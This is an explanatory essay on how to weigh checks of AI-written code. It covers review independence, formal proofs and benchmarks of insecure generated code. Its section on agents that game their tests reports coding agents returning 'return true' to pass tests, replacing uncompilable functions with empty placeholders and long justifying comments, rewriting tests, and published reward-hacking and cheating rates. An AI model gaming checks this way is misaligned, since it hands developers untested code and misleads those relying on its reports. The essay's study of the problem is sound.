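Multiplying the (1 − d) terms is only correct if the checks are independent, and they usually aren't, because some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose half of all vulnerabilities are easy to find and half are hard, and each check finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, or 50% overall. If two such checks were independent, they would together miss 25% of vulnerabilities. Instead, they miss 1% of the easy ones and 81% of the hard ones, or 41% overall. For the library, adding the second check would save $180,000, not the $500,000 that the formula predicts.

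Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which greater complexity made 385 developers more likely to accept incorrect code. A second human reviewer may well struggle in the same places as the first, even if the two never speak to each other.

An AI reviewer may miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the code. In *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate a one-line C function into Python. The function adds one to an integer. In C, the result is undefined if the integer is already the largest the variable can hold, so the program might crash or the number might wrap around to a negative value. In Python, the number just gets larger. All three models produced the same translation, and none caught the difference. This is one small example, the models are now a year old, and they were translating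 rather than reviewing. But if one had reviewed another's translation, it might well have approved it.

Supporters of grading can reply that a team can deliberately make its checks independent. In aviation, much of the extra rigour at the top levels comes from having someone else verify the work. Software teams can similarly combine checks that work in different ways, such as a scanner and a person who tries to attack the program. Böckeler told a conference in March 2026 that people like to have a review done in a separate context window (with no memory of the coding session) or by a different model, according to DevClass' *AI for software developers is in a 'dangerous state'* (2026). A fresh context removes assumptions that built up during the session, but not those the model acquired in training. A cautious team could also count two similar checks as one.

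### Checks that cannot see the flaw

Even when the average d is high, d can be near zero for the flaw that matters. Yardeni demonstrates this with a service that sends users a six-digit login code and allows five guesses. For each guess, the service reads the number of failed guesses so far, compares it with the limit, adds one and stores the new number. If many guesses arrive at once, the service can read the same old number for several of them before it stores a new one. In Yardeni's test, 47 of 50 guesses got through, which raises an attacker's chance of hitting the code from 1 in 200,000 with five guesses to about 1 in 21,000.

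Yardeni then ran a race detector, a tool that checks whether parts of a running program access the same memory unsafely at the same time. It reported eight problems. Switching to a storage type designed for simultaneous access stopped the warnings, and the test passed. But the program still read, compared and stored the number in separate steps, so two simultaneous guesses could still both get through. Fixing this required locking the whole sequence so that it handled only one guess at a time.

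For the flaw that remained after the first repair, the race detector's d was zero. By the formula, running it again would save nothing, and a clean result should not make the developer any less worried, though in practice it tends to reassure people. Timing leaks pose a similar problem. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute rates its secure-coding rules partly by whether a violation is detectable, and its unfinished entry *DRD25. Use constant-time encryption* appears to mark violations of this rule as not detectable.

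A team's past record may also overstate d for generated code. *AIRA* (2026) argues that such code is especially likely to keep running and report success while breaking a guarantee it should uphold, possibly because training rewards code that looks right to human evaluators. For example, a routine might fail to write a security log and continue as if it had succeeded. If *AIRA*'s hypothesis is correct, reviewers who learned to spot human mistakes will catch fewer of these failures than their record suggests.

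Detectability can also fall over time. The consultancy codecentric observed that after four to six weeks of letting AI work autonomously, its clients' teams mostly said "looks good" and rarely asked for another check. Böckeler also worries that developers who let AI write the code get less of the experience they need to understand it. She said, "The longer it goes without supervision, the more I have to review afterwards," so c can rise while d falls.

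This is consistent with the graded position, since low detectability is one of Böckeler's reasons for taking more care. But it means a team should estimate d separately for each kind of flaw it fears. ASVS 5.0 can help because it has separate requirements for accessing shared data safely and for performing a check and the action that depends on it as a single step. A reviewer working through both requirements would have had a reason to look for the flaw in Yardeni's example even after the race detector stopped reporting races.

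If no practical check can find a serious flaw, developers can only write the code another way or do without it. *How to tackle unreliability of coding assistants*, an earlier article in the series that includes Böckeler's, describes a developer who had to set a security header, an instruction that tells browsers which content a page may load. The developer knew nothing about the header and first asked an AI assistant. Not wanting to rely on its answer for a security matter, the developer then used a trusted reference instead.

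### Losses that nobody can estimate

L is the hardest number to estimate. It depends on who attacks and what else they can reach, and the worst cases may be so rare that a team has no experience of them. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, left its whole database open to outsiders until a security firm noticed in February 2026. The data included 1.5 million authentication tokens, which give access to accounts. Before that, the project might have looked like it had little at stake. *AI-Generated Code Is Creating a New Kind of Safety Risk* (Ries, 2026) uses the case to warn that AI coding tools give people false confidence.

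However, a rough estimate is often enough. If a flaw in the library could cost anywhere from $1 million to $100 million, the $20,000 audit would save between $60,000 and $6 million, which is more than its price even at the low end. For the web application, any estimate between $3,000 and $330,000 leads to the same decision to pay for the review and skip the audit. Uncertainty matters mainly when the range includes a threshold where the decision changes, and a team can then treat the code as more sensitive or find out more.

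Teams can also avoid using dollar amounts. A post on the website of the IET, an engineering institution, suggests starting a review by asking who is affected if the change is wrong, what breaks, and who would notice. It advises against judging a change by its size, since a one-line change to an access policy may deserve more scrutiny than a large documentation update, and a small piece of code that retries failed payments may be riskier than a broad reorganisation of an internal tool. Grading each change separately also means teams don't have to rely on a single label for the whole project, which may be wrong for some of its parts.

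A more serious problem is that the person choosing the checks may not bear the loss. The maintainers of a free library would bear very little of the $10 million loss, most of which would fall on users. If they counted only their own loss of $10,000, the $20,000 audit would appear to save only $600. The formula works for society as a whole only if L includes everyone's losses, and maintainers who do include them may still be unable to afford the audit.

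### Code that moves to a more sensitive place

Developers decide how much to check code based on its current use, but code is easy to copy and prototypes tend to stay in use. "Vibe coding", which means programming by prompting an AI without looking at the code, has itself spread beyond its original setting. Andrej Karpathy, the AI researcher whose post made the phrase famous, said it was most appropriate for weekend projects. O'Reilly reports that the programmer Simon Willison was frustrated that few people discussing vibe coding had read that far into the post. *Vibe Coding* similarly recommends the practice for disposable software, prototypes and applications that people build for their own use.

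Even a small chance that a prototype will be reused can justify reviewing it. On the earlier figures, the $300 review isn't worth buying for a prototype with $1,000 at stake. But suppose some prototypes become web applications with $50,000 at stake and nobody reviews them again. If the chance of that is more than about 4%, the average amount at stake exceeds the $3,000 threshold, and the team should review every prototype at the start.

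The team would gain more by waiting to review prototypes until just before real customers use them. If one prototype in ten becomes a product, reviewing only those that do gains an average of $470 per prototype after paying for the reviews, compared with $290 for reviewing them all at the start. But this larger gain depends on someone noticing when a prototype becomes a product, which can happen without anyone deciding it should. For example, a salesperson might show a demonstration to a customer, who starts putting real data into it.

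Unchecked code can also affect code written later. According to Programmer DD's summary, how likely an AI is to make mistakes depends partly on the state of the codebase, including whether it contains good patterns or many hacks. If a prototype's shortcuts stay in the codebase, an agent may imitate them in more important code later, which raises q there too.

Sound code can become unsafe when it is reused, even if nobody changes it. Yardeni's login service counts guesses on a single server. If a company runs it on ten servers that each keep their own count, an attacker who spreads guesses across them gets fifty attempts instead of five. Reuse can also make cryptographic code unsafe. A routine may take the same time whatever the secret is, but the standards for protocols that use it often call for further operations on secret data that are difficult or impossible to perform in constant time.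 The program can then leak a secret that the routine itself protected.

Yardeni proposes sorting every known risk into those the service defends against and those the business accepts, and writing both down. The problem with several servers is on the accepted list, so another team that reads the list before reusing the code will know to solve that problem first. A team can also build limits into the system, such as by giving prototypes no access to real customer data, which keeps L low even if someone forgets the rule. Both measures work best inside one organisation, where people can enforce them. A stranger who copies a function from a public repository, or an agent working for them, may never see the list of accepted risks.

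## Relying on proofs and automated tests instead of human reading

StrongDM, which sells software that companies use to control access to their systems, set up a team in July 2025 that works under two rules: humans must not write code, and humans must not review it. A flaw in StrongDM's software could let an attacker into many of its customers, so anyone who matched checking to the harm a failure could do would want people to read its code closely. McCarthy (2026), the company's technology chief, calls the result a software factory in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. According to StrongDM, people still define what a system should do, which situations it has to handle and what constraints matter, and agents then write the code, test it and revise it until it passes. Simon Willison (2026), who had seen a demonstration, described this as the "dark factory" level of AI use, a name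 that Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) traces to factories that robots run with the lights off.

In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) would also stop having people read the code, but he wants stronger evidence that it works. He would have the AI prove its code correct, and would then prefer that code to anything handwritten. StrongDM's evidence comes from running a program many times, whereas a formal proof covers every input that its statement includes.

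### Why people might stop reading

One reason to rely on proofs and tests is that AI can write code much faster than people can carefully read it. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the change added just over a million lines and that Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute at peak. Assuming a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, one minute of that peak output would take more than three hours to review, and the whole change would take about 2,500 hours, well over a year of full-time work. A team could hire more reviewers, but it would lose much of what it gained by using AI. It would more likely skim the code, which can be worse than not reading it if skimming leads people to drop other checks.

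Readers also consider only the inputs they think of, while a proof covers the rest too. Kleppmann expects developers to treat generated code like the machine code from a compiler, which they rarely read. Böckeler rejects that comparison because language models, unlike compilers, are unpredictable. Kleppmann has a good answer, at least for properties that someone can state. The model can write nonsense as long as the proof checker is reliable, because this small program rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

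Until recently, proofs cost too much for most software. Kleppmann's example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which had 8,700 lines of code in 2009. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a working day per line of code. At $1,000 a day, proving a 72-line change correct (the median pull request in DX's sample) would cost $36,000. If a proof, like the $300 review in the earlier example, ruled out half of all vulnerabilities, it would save $1 million on a change to the cryptographic library and $5,000 on a change to the web application. Proofs were therefore worth buying for the library even at the old price, and would be worth buying for the web application once they cost less than $5,000 per change.

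Few library developers paid for proofs of their code. Kleppmann also blames this on bugs harming users rather than developers, and he guesses that only a few hundred people in the world know how to write such proofs. Of these two obstacles, AI could remove only the shortage of experts.

### What Bun's tests could replace

Sumner relied mainly on tests. Bun's test suite is in TypeScript, a third language, so he could run the same tests on the old version and the new one. On one platform they make almost 1.4 million checks. Other instances of Claude also reviewed every change. The work took 11 days and about $165,000 of AI use, and Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. He merged the result once the full suite passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

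The Rust version of Bun fixes 128 bugs in the Zig version. The port also introduced 19 known regressions (features that stopped working), all of which Bun's developers have since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line checked for a programming mistake and also added a file to a list. In Zig that line always runs, but the Rust compiler removes it from the version that users get, so the program never added the file. The tests didn't catch this, and a person comparing the two versions side by side could easily have missed it too.

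The old version of Bun already defined the right answer for almost everything the new one had to do, whereas a team writing new software has to work out the correct results to test for. Sumner also read a lot of the code, so his approach was closer to spot-checking than to StrongDM's rule. He monitored the agents' output for most of the 11 days, checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies, and compared many of the Rust files with the Zig originals himself.

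Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, went further and had 16 agents write a C compiler from scratch. They wrote 100,000 lines for just under $20,000, and the compiler can build the Linux kernel, though not every program. Carlini advised others to write extremely good tests. But he used to break into systems for a living to find their weaknesses, and the project left him uneasy. According to SoylentNews' *Claude Opus 4.6 spends $20K trying to write a C compiler*, he called it a real concern that programmers might deploy software they had never personally verified.

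### Agents that game their tests

Tests are weaker evidence if the agent writes code to pass them rather than to do the job. Early on, McCarthy's team had agents that passed narrowly written tests with a function containing only "return true", which would let everyone in if it were used as a login check.

Sumner had similar trouble. When he told Claude to get every part of Bun to compile, it replaced the functions that wouldn't compile with empty placeholders and wrote suspiciously long comments to justify its workarounds. He noticed only because he was watching. He then told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

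Gaming of this kind is called reward hacking. The AI security company Gray Swan (2026) began publishing rates for it on 1 December. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. How far developers can trust a passing test therefore depends heavily on which model wrote the code.

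Measured cheating rates also depend on the benchmark. On CheatBench, run by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 was again among the most honest models, but its rate was 11%, and the next best model's was 39%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. One of CheatBench's developers told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control.

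Even the lowest cheating rates add up over many tasks. If an agent does 100 tasks that each give it a chance to cheat, the probability that it cheats at least once is about 55% at a rate of 0.8% per task, and more than 98% at 4.1%. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes a Gray Swan report, which warns that agents get such chances many times a day in ordinary work. When an agent cheats on a test, that piece of code hasn't really been tested, though it may not contain a vulnerability.

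Agents can rewrite tests stored in the codebase, so McCarthy's team at StrongDM often keeps its important tests, which it calls scenarios, outside the codebase. Each scenario describes something a user wants to do from start to finish, and a language model judges whether the software managed it. The team then estimates what fraction of all the runs would satisfy the user. It has also built working imitations of services such as Slack, Jira and Google Docs, so that it can run thousands of scenarios an hour without overloading the real services.

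This makes cheating harder, but the satisfaction score is still an average over sampled behaviour, so it measures reliability in ordinary use, not security. A customer who gets the right invoice is satisfied, even if the same page would show that invoice to anybody. StrongDM could write scenarios in which one customer asks for another's invoice, but this only covers the attacks that someone thinks of.

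### Proving a small function

Rust attracted Sumner partly because its compiler rules out some flaws for every input. Many of Bun's old bugs involved using memory after releasing it, or releasing it twice. In ordinary Rust, such a mistake stops the program from compiling. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers have to prevent these mistakes themselves. A formal proof can guarantee, for every input, almost any property that someone can write down precisely.

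Suppose a program is searching a sorted list and needs the position halfway between two others, low and high. The obvious formula is (low + high) / 2, rounded down. But if the computer stores each position in 32 bits, the largest number it can hold is 4,294,967,295, and larger sums wrap round, starting again from zero. With low at 3 billion and high at 4 billion, the formula gives about 1.35 billion, which isn't between them. The formula low + (high − low) / 2 avoids the problem, and we can prove that it always does.

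The proof starts from a specification, a precise statement of what the function must do. Here it could be that for any 32-bit numbers with low ≤ high, the result m satisfies low ≤ m ≤ high. The claim to prove is that the function meets this specification for every such pair. There are about 9 × 10^18 pairs, too many to test one by one. The proof takes three steps:

1. Let d = high − low. Since low ≤ high, d is at least 0 and at most high, so it fits in 32 bits.
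2. Let k be half of d, rounded down. Then k is between 0 and d.
3. Adding low gives low ≤ low + k ≤ low + d = high. Since high fits in 32 bits, low + k does too.

An AI can write these steps in the language of a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, and the checker confirms that each one follows from what came before. The obvious formula can't be proved correct this way, because the proof would have to show that low + high fits in 32 bits, which isn't always true. The checker would reject a proof that skipped that step.

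But a function that always returns low also satisfies this specification, and a search that used it might never finish. An agent looking for a shortcut could submit such a function with a valid proof, much as StrongDM's agents submitted "return true". A better specification would also require m − low and high − m to differ by at most one. The correct function meets this requirement because the two distances are k and d − k, which are equal if d is even and differ by one if d is odd.

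Even with a good specification, anyone who relies on the proof has to trust several other things. The proof assumes that low ≤ high. If another part of the program passes in 5 for low and 3 for high, the subtraction wraps round and the result is more than 2 billion. The compiler might translate correct source code into faulty machine code, and the hardware might not behave as its makers describe.

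The checker could also have a bug, but it is probably the easiest part to trust. In Lean, a small piece of code called the kernel checks the proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Mathematicians already rely on this kind of checking. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 is about 17 million lines of Lean, which nobody could read. But mathematicians have known the statement of the Riemann hypothesis for well over a century, while a software team has to write a new specification for each program and can easily get it wrong.

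### The proofs of 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, showed how much AI had reduced the work of producing proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to find any that make it fail.

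A fuzz test uses a small program to feed each input to the library being tested. Claude turned existing fuzz tests into mathematical specifications and wrote proofs for 239 entry points, the places where outside data enters a library. Rocq then checked the proofs, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software"). A typical proof shows that the test program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, whereas fuzzing can only show that it survived the inputs tried.

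RBC-Ukraine reports that the work exposed hundreds of errors, including some that ordinary testing had missed for years. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Few people reading the code would think of that case, and a fuzzer that mostly tries small, fast inputs would be unlikely to reach it. Another bug was a counter that dropped below zero and could make a decompression routine write outside its allotted memory. The errors also included a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files. Claude repaired the faults it found and then proved the repaired code correct.

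The proofs apply to compiled machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. But they cover only machine code for RISC-V processors, and compiling the same library for an Intel or Arm chip produces different machine code. The proofs also assume a single-threaded program (one that does one thing at a time) running in a mathematical model of Linux. Yardeni's login counter failed only when guesses arrived simultaneously, so a proof that assumes a single thread would not have revealed that flaw. Each proof also concerns a particular test program, so it may not cover an application that calls the library in another way.

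These proofs are about 900 times as long as seL4's, and no group of specialists could have written them by hand. At half a day per line, proving 123 libraries of 10,000 lines each would take roughly 2,800 person-years. But the comparison with seL4 overstates the gain, because the seL4 researchers proved that their kernel does what its specification requires, which is much harder than proving that a program won't crash. Machine-written proofs may also be longer than they need to be. So far, it has become easy to prove only that a library is free of certain common and dangerous flaws, though that is still very useful for widely used libraries.

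### Flaws outside the proof

A proof of memory safety doesn't establish that only the right people can read an invoice. The page that returns any invoice to anyone would pass, because it never misuses memory. Someone could add a specification that the server sends an invoice only to the user who owns it, but that would shut out the company's accountants and a customer's colleague who pays the bills. Each exception makes the specification longer and adds another chance of a mistake. Metz, writing in *Cyber Defence* about the start-ups now building AI verification tools, similarly points out that someone first has to set down how an application should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will happen once people use it.

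An Anthropic experiment suggests that finding logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule it should follow, depends heavily on knowing the rule. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 older versions of software containing 21 known logic bugs. One method was to reason through why the code must be correct, as in a proof but without a checker. This method found eight of the bugs when Claude had to work out the rules from the code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rules, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws in macOS, Linux* (2026). The researchers supplied exactly the rule that each bug broke, which is more help than a developer could usually give. Still, Claude evidently recovered some unwritten rules by itself, so an AI might also help to write specifications.

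People would then have to read the specifications. Succinct, a cryptography company, tried this when it had Claude prove theorems about the company's protocols. Its staff compared the theorems in Lean with the English versions in their paper, which was much easier with the two side by side. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that writing the definitions everything else depended on was harder than getting the proofs. The work also exposed an overstated security claim in 30 pages of dense mathematics. Succinct had described one protocol as perfectly zero-knowledge, meaning that it reveals nothing about a secret, when it may reveal a negligible amount. The mistake made no practical difference.

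Flaws can also lie in code that the proofs don't cover. Ten AI agents built and proved lean-zip, a compression library in Lean, without human help, according to kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers*. A later search for bugs used Claude and ran the library 105 million times. It found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered, according to jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). At least one was in Lean's runtime, the support code that Lean programs need to run.

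A proved cryptographic library would have similar gaps. Its developers might prove that an encryption routine always produces the right output, but prove nothing about the code that reads keys from a file or picks the fastest version of the routine for a given processor. Even the proved routine could leak a secret through its timing, which a proof about outputs doesn't cover. The developers could prove a timing property too, but they would have to prove it for the machine code, since a compiler can introduce timing differences that aren't in the source.

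Proofs also need upkeep. Quentin Ochem (2026), in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, describes memory-handling code that he proved correct seven years earlier. The code hasn't changed and is still correct, but the latest version of the proving tool can no longer prove it. He knew how to fix this but didn't have the days it would take, so he gave the job to an AI agent. A checker can confirm that an agent's repaired proof is valid but can't detect whether the agent weakened the specification to make the proof work, so a person should at least read any changes to the specification.

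## How often generated code is insecure

Researchers started measuring the security of generated code in 2021, soon after GitHub released Copilot, a completion tool built on an OpenAI model. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) wrote 89 unfinished programs, each designed so that an obvious way of finishing it could introduce a particular kind of security flaw. Copilot suggested up to 25 endings for each, which produced 1,689 usable programs. About 40% of them were vulnerable.

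In one scenario Copilot had to turn three random numbers into text. Its top suggestion reserved 32 characters for each number, but such a number can need 48, so the program could write past the end of the reserved space. The surrounding code also made a big difference. When Copilot had to write code that checks whether a user is a moderator, 11 of its 22 programs had passwords or similar secrets written into the code, but only 1 of 22 did when the unfinished program already loaded its database password from elsewhere.

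Researchers still cite the 40% figure, but it comes from testing a five-year-old model on tasks chosen because they are easy to get wrong. Pearce and colleagues checked each program only for the one kind of flaw its scenario made likely, using a scanner where possible and reading the code themselves where it wasn't. They didn't check whether the programs worked.

### Working code that attackers can break

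In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on six recent models a harder test in October. They took 150 vulnerabilities from real software, removed the code that contained each one, and had the agents rewrite it from a specification. They did this three times for each vulnerability, removing a few functions, whole files or a large part of the program, which made 450 tasks. The specifications describe what the code must do but leave out security. One set of hidden tests then checks whether the code works, and another attacks the running program.

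Many of the attack tests that Wu and colleagues inherited only searched the source code for certain text, so a vulnerable program could pass if it contained the right comment. They rewrote these tests, then pasted the repair into the vulnerable code as comments and confirmed that the code still failed.

Between 73.6% and 91.3% of the solutions worked, depending on the model. Claude Fable 5 did best on security, but only 25.1% of its solutions both worked and withstood the attacks, compared with 16.4% to 24.7% for the other five models. Someone who accepted Claude Fable 5's code whenever it worked would have accepted a vulnerability about 72% of the time. Wu and colleagues didn't test Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which may do better.

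Kimi-K3 produced the most working solutions and the fewest secure ones. One task was to write code that imports settings from an uploaded archive. Kimi-K3 wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a problem with corrupt archives. But its code read the uploaded files with a function that creates any object a file names, so an attacker could use an upload to write files on the server. None of the checks used a malicious archive.

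The models also tended to fail on the same tasks. All six failed on 56% of the tasks, compared with the roughly 24% expected if their failures had been independent. Even so, at least one model produced a secure solution for 198 tasks, compared with 113 for Claude Fable 5 alone. Wu and colleagues conclude that having a second model review the first model's code would help. That is plausible, but they tested only whether the models could write secure code, not whether they could spot each other's mistakes.

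### Rules that nobody wrote down

The results varied a lot with the kind of flaw. These figures combine all six models.

| Kind of flaw | What it can let an attacker do | Solutions that worked | Solutions that worked and were secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Read or write outside the allotted memory | 77.5% | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | Reach files outside a permitted folder | 89.4% | 24.3% |
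| Injection | Run commands hidden in ordinary input | 86.4% | 23.9% |
| Deserialization | Create harmful objects from uploaded data | 96.8% | 19.0% |
| Access control | See or change what belongs to someone else | 91.7% | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | Send input the program should refuse | 85.4% | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | Make the server fetch things it shouldn't | 89.7% | 2.4% |
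| Information exposure | Receive data that should stay private | 88.2% | 0.7% |

The agents did best where the defence is part of writing the code well. In one memory-safety task, an image program had to follow a list of references that could be empty. Five of the six models wrote code that handled an empty list safely. The record of Qwen3.8-Max's work shows no sign that it considered an attack, and it seems to have checked for an empty list because programmers normally write such loops that way. GPT-5.6-Sol left the check out, as the original developers had, and its program crashed on every malformed image.

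The models did worst when the code had to enforce rules about who may do what. In a task based on LocalAI, a program that runs AI models on a company's own machines, the server fetches a file from an address that the user supplies. All six models wrote code that found the file and read it without checking that it was inside the folder users are allowed to read from, so an attacker could read the server's list of user accounts.

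Seven of the 150 vulnerabilities let a user reach other people's records by changing an identifier, as with the web page that returns any invoice to anyone who requests it. The agents wrote working code in 98.4% of their attempts at these tasks and secure code in 19.8%. For information exposure, they produced one secure solution in 144 attempts.

Nobody told the agents in the benchmark who was allowed to see the invoices, and they couldn't ask, as a human developer could. Agents seldom ask in ordinary use either. *SWE-chat* (2026), which examines real sessions with coding agents, reports that agents such as Claude Code ask a clarifying question in only 3% of turns. If the user doesn't think of a rule and the agent doesn't ask about it, the finished program won't enforce it.

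### Why the figures differ so much

Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives a much higher pass rate. Models passed its security tests 56% of the time on average, and GPT-5.5, the best of the 11 new models it covers, passed 68%. Veracode sells tools that find and fix insecure code, so it benefits if these results worry people, but the trend is still informative because it has run the same tests repeatedly. According to The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026), the average was 55% when the series began, and the previous year's best model scored 72%. The average has barely changed, while models have improved enormously at other kinds of programming.

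Pass rates varied widely around the 56% average, depending on the type of flaw. Models passed 87% of the tests for weak cryptography (a much narrower matter than writing a cryptographic library) and 83% of those for SQL injection. They passed only 15% for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run a script in another visitor's browser, and 12% for log injection, in which an attacker forges entries in a program's records. The average therefore depends heavily on the mix of flaws tested. Results also varied by programming language, with pass rates of 63% for Python and 30% for Java.

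Results vary widely between tests, even for a single kind of flaw. The table shows the share of programs that the testers judged secure.

| Kind of flaw | Pearce and colleagues, Copilot in 2021 | Veracode, models in 2026 | Wu and colleagues, working code in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 42% | 83% | 24% |
| Cross-site scripting | 81% | 15% | 35% |

Copilot in 2021 was surely not better at preventing cross-site scripting than models are now. The testers set different tasks, and Pearce and colleagues counted Copilot's code as secure even if it passed a user's name to another part of the program that might not make the name safe to display.

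Wu and colleagues, by contrast, looked for difficult cases. Public vulnerabilities make up 115 of their 150 cases, and in selecting these they favoured ones whose fixes had changed many files and lines in a large project. Neither they nor Veracode mentioned security in the prompt, so both measured what models do when the user doesn't ask for secure code.

The results also depend on how the code is graded. For *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) had four Claude models write Python programs for 26 security-related prompts and checked them with two scanners. The scanners found no flaws in 54.4% of Claude Opus 4.8's first drafts and 30.6% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. These tasks were probably easier than Wu and colleagues', and a scanner is also an easier test to pass than an attack. In *SoK*, a survey of research on secure code generation, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn that a scanner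 can miss a flaw that an attack would reveal.

Scanners can also raise false alarms, and the result depends on which scanner the researchers use. *SecDrift* (2026) ran two scanners, Bandit and Semgrep, on the same generated programs. Bandit flagged 515, and Semgrep flagged 363 of those and no others. With Semgrep alone, the measured rate of insecure code would have been 30% lower.

These percentages don't measure the chance that the next change to a particular program contains a vulnerability, because the testers chose tasks in which one was possible. Much ordinary work, such as moving a button, leaves little room for one. A team calculating whether a check is worthwhile therefore can't use 44% or 72% as the chance that a change is flawed. The results by kind of flaw are more useful, because they suggest that the chance is highest in access rules and the handling of private data.

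### What a security instruction changes

Wu and colleagues reran four of the models with one extra sentence asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. This raised the share of solutions that both worked and were secure from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6-Sol, from 22.0% to 37.6% for Qwen3.8-Max, and from 21.3% to 38.2% for GLM-5.3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro hardly improved, from 18.0% to 19.1%. The share of solutions that worked, whether or not they were secure, changed by at most about three percentage points for any of the four models.

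Adding the sentence takes no effort and improved the results considerably. But almost half of GPT-5.6-Sol's working solutions were still vulnerable, and information exposure and server-side request forgery remained among the worst-scoring categories.

Wu and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to a lack of knowledge about secure coding. Patir and colleagues partly disagree. They asked a range of models 6,382 questions about secure-coding rules. The models mostly understood the rules well but often failed to apply them when writing code. The effect of the reminder supports Patir and colleagues, because it nearly doubled one model's score without containing any information about security. A model also can't work out from general knowledge which data a particular company wants to keep private, so the prompt would have to state the rule to prevent those flaws.

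More specific instructions seem to work better. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) used BaxBench, a benchmark in which models build the server side of web applications and testers then attack them. When the prompts named the dangers that the tests covered, between 83% and 91% of the working applications withstood the attacks in each of three runs of 28 tasks. This result is unrealistically good, because developers rarely know in advance which attacks to expect, and those who do have much less need of the model's judgement.

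Surikov cites several earlier experiments in which detailed instructions reduced vulnerabilities, in one case by 94.5%. Patir and colleagues urge caution about such results, because researchers have usually measured them with scanners, and a model may learn to write code that the scanner doesn't flag but that isn't much safer. Surikov also gave the models a list of problems in their own code to fix, and between 15% and 22% of the repairs introduced a new kind of problem.

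Existing code also affects what a model writes, as it did with Copilot in the moderator example. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) compares how agents perform the same tasks when the surrounding code is secure and when it is insecure. In web backends, insecure surrounding code lowered the share of correct and secure solutions by 3.4% on average. In 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, where the agents wrote code critical to memory safety, the average gap was 35.4%. Programmer DD's warning that agents pick up bad habits from a messy codebase seems right, though the effect may be small in some kinds of software.

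In Wu and colleagues' tests, three of the six models produced secure solutions more often when they rebuilt a large part of a program than when they filled in a single function, and the other three did so less often. GPT-5.6-Sol's share of secure solutions rose from 20.0% for single functions to 30.7% for the largest tasks, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 22.7% to 16.0%. Wu and colleagues suggest that surrounding code also explains the improvements, but the mixed results make this less clear.

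### AI-written code in public repositories

Researchers can avoid artificial tasks by studying code that people have published. They then have to work out which code an AI wrote, and they usually can't run it, so they rely on scanners or searches for suspicious text.

Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, scanned 7,703 GitHub files whose authors credited an AI tool, usually ChatGPT, and found a recognised type of weakness in 12.1% of them. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that 15.4% of 675 pull requests in which AI agents worked on security introduced at least one new scanner finding. Both figures are far lower than the failure rates in the benchmarks, as one would expect when the code includes plenty of ordinary work.

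Studies that do include human code disagree. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) searched 8,933 pull requests from late 2024 to mid-2025 for text patterns that suggest eight kinds of weakness. The patterns appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of those by people on the same or similar projects. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for a person's, so it had far more code that could contain a flaw. Per line, the differences between agents and people were negligible.

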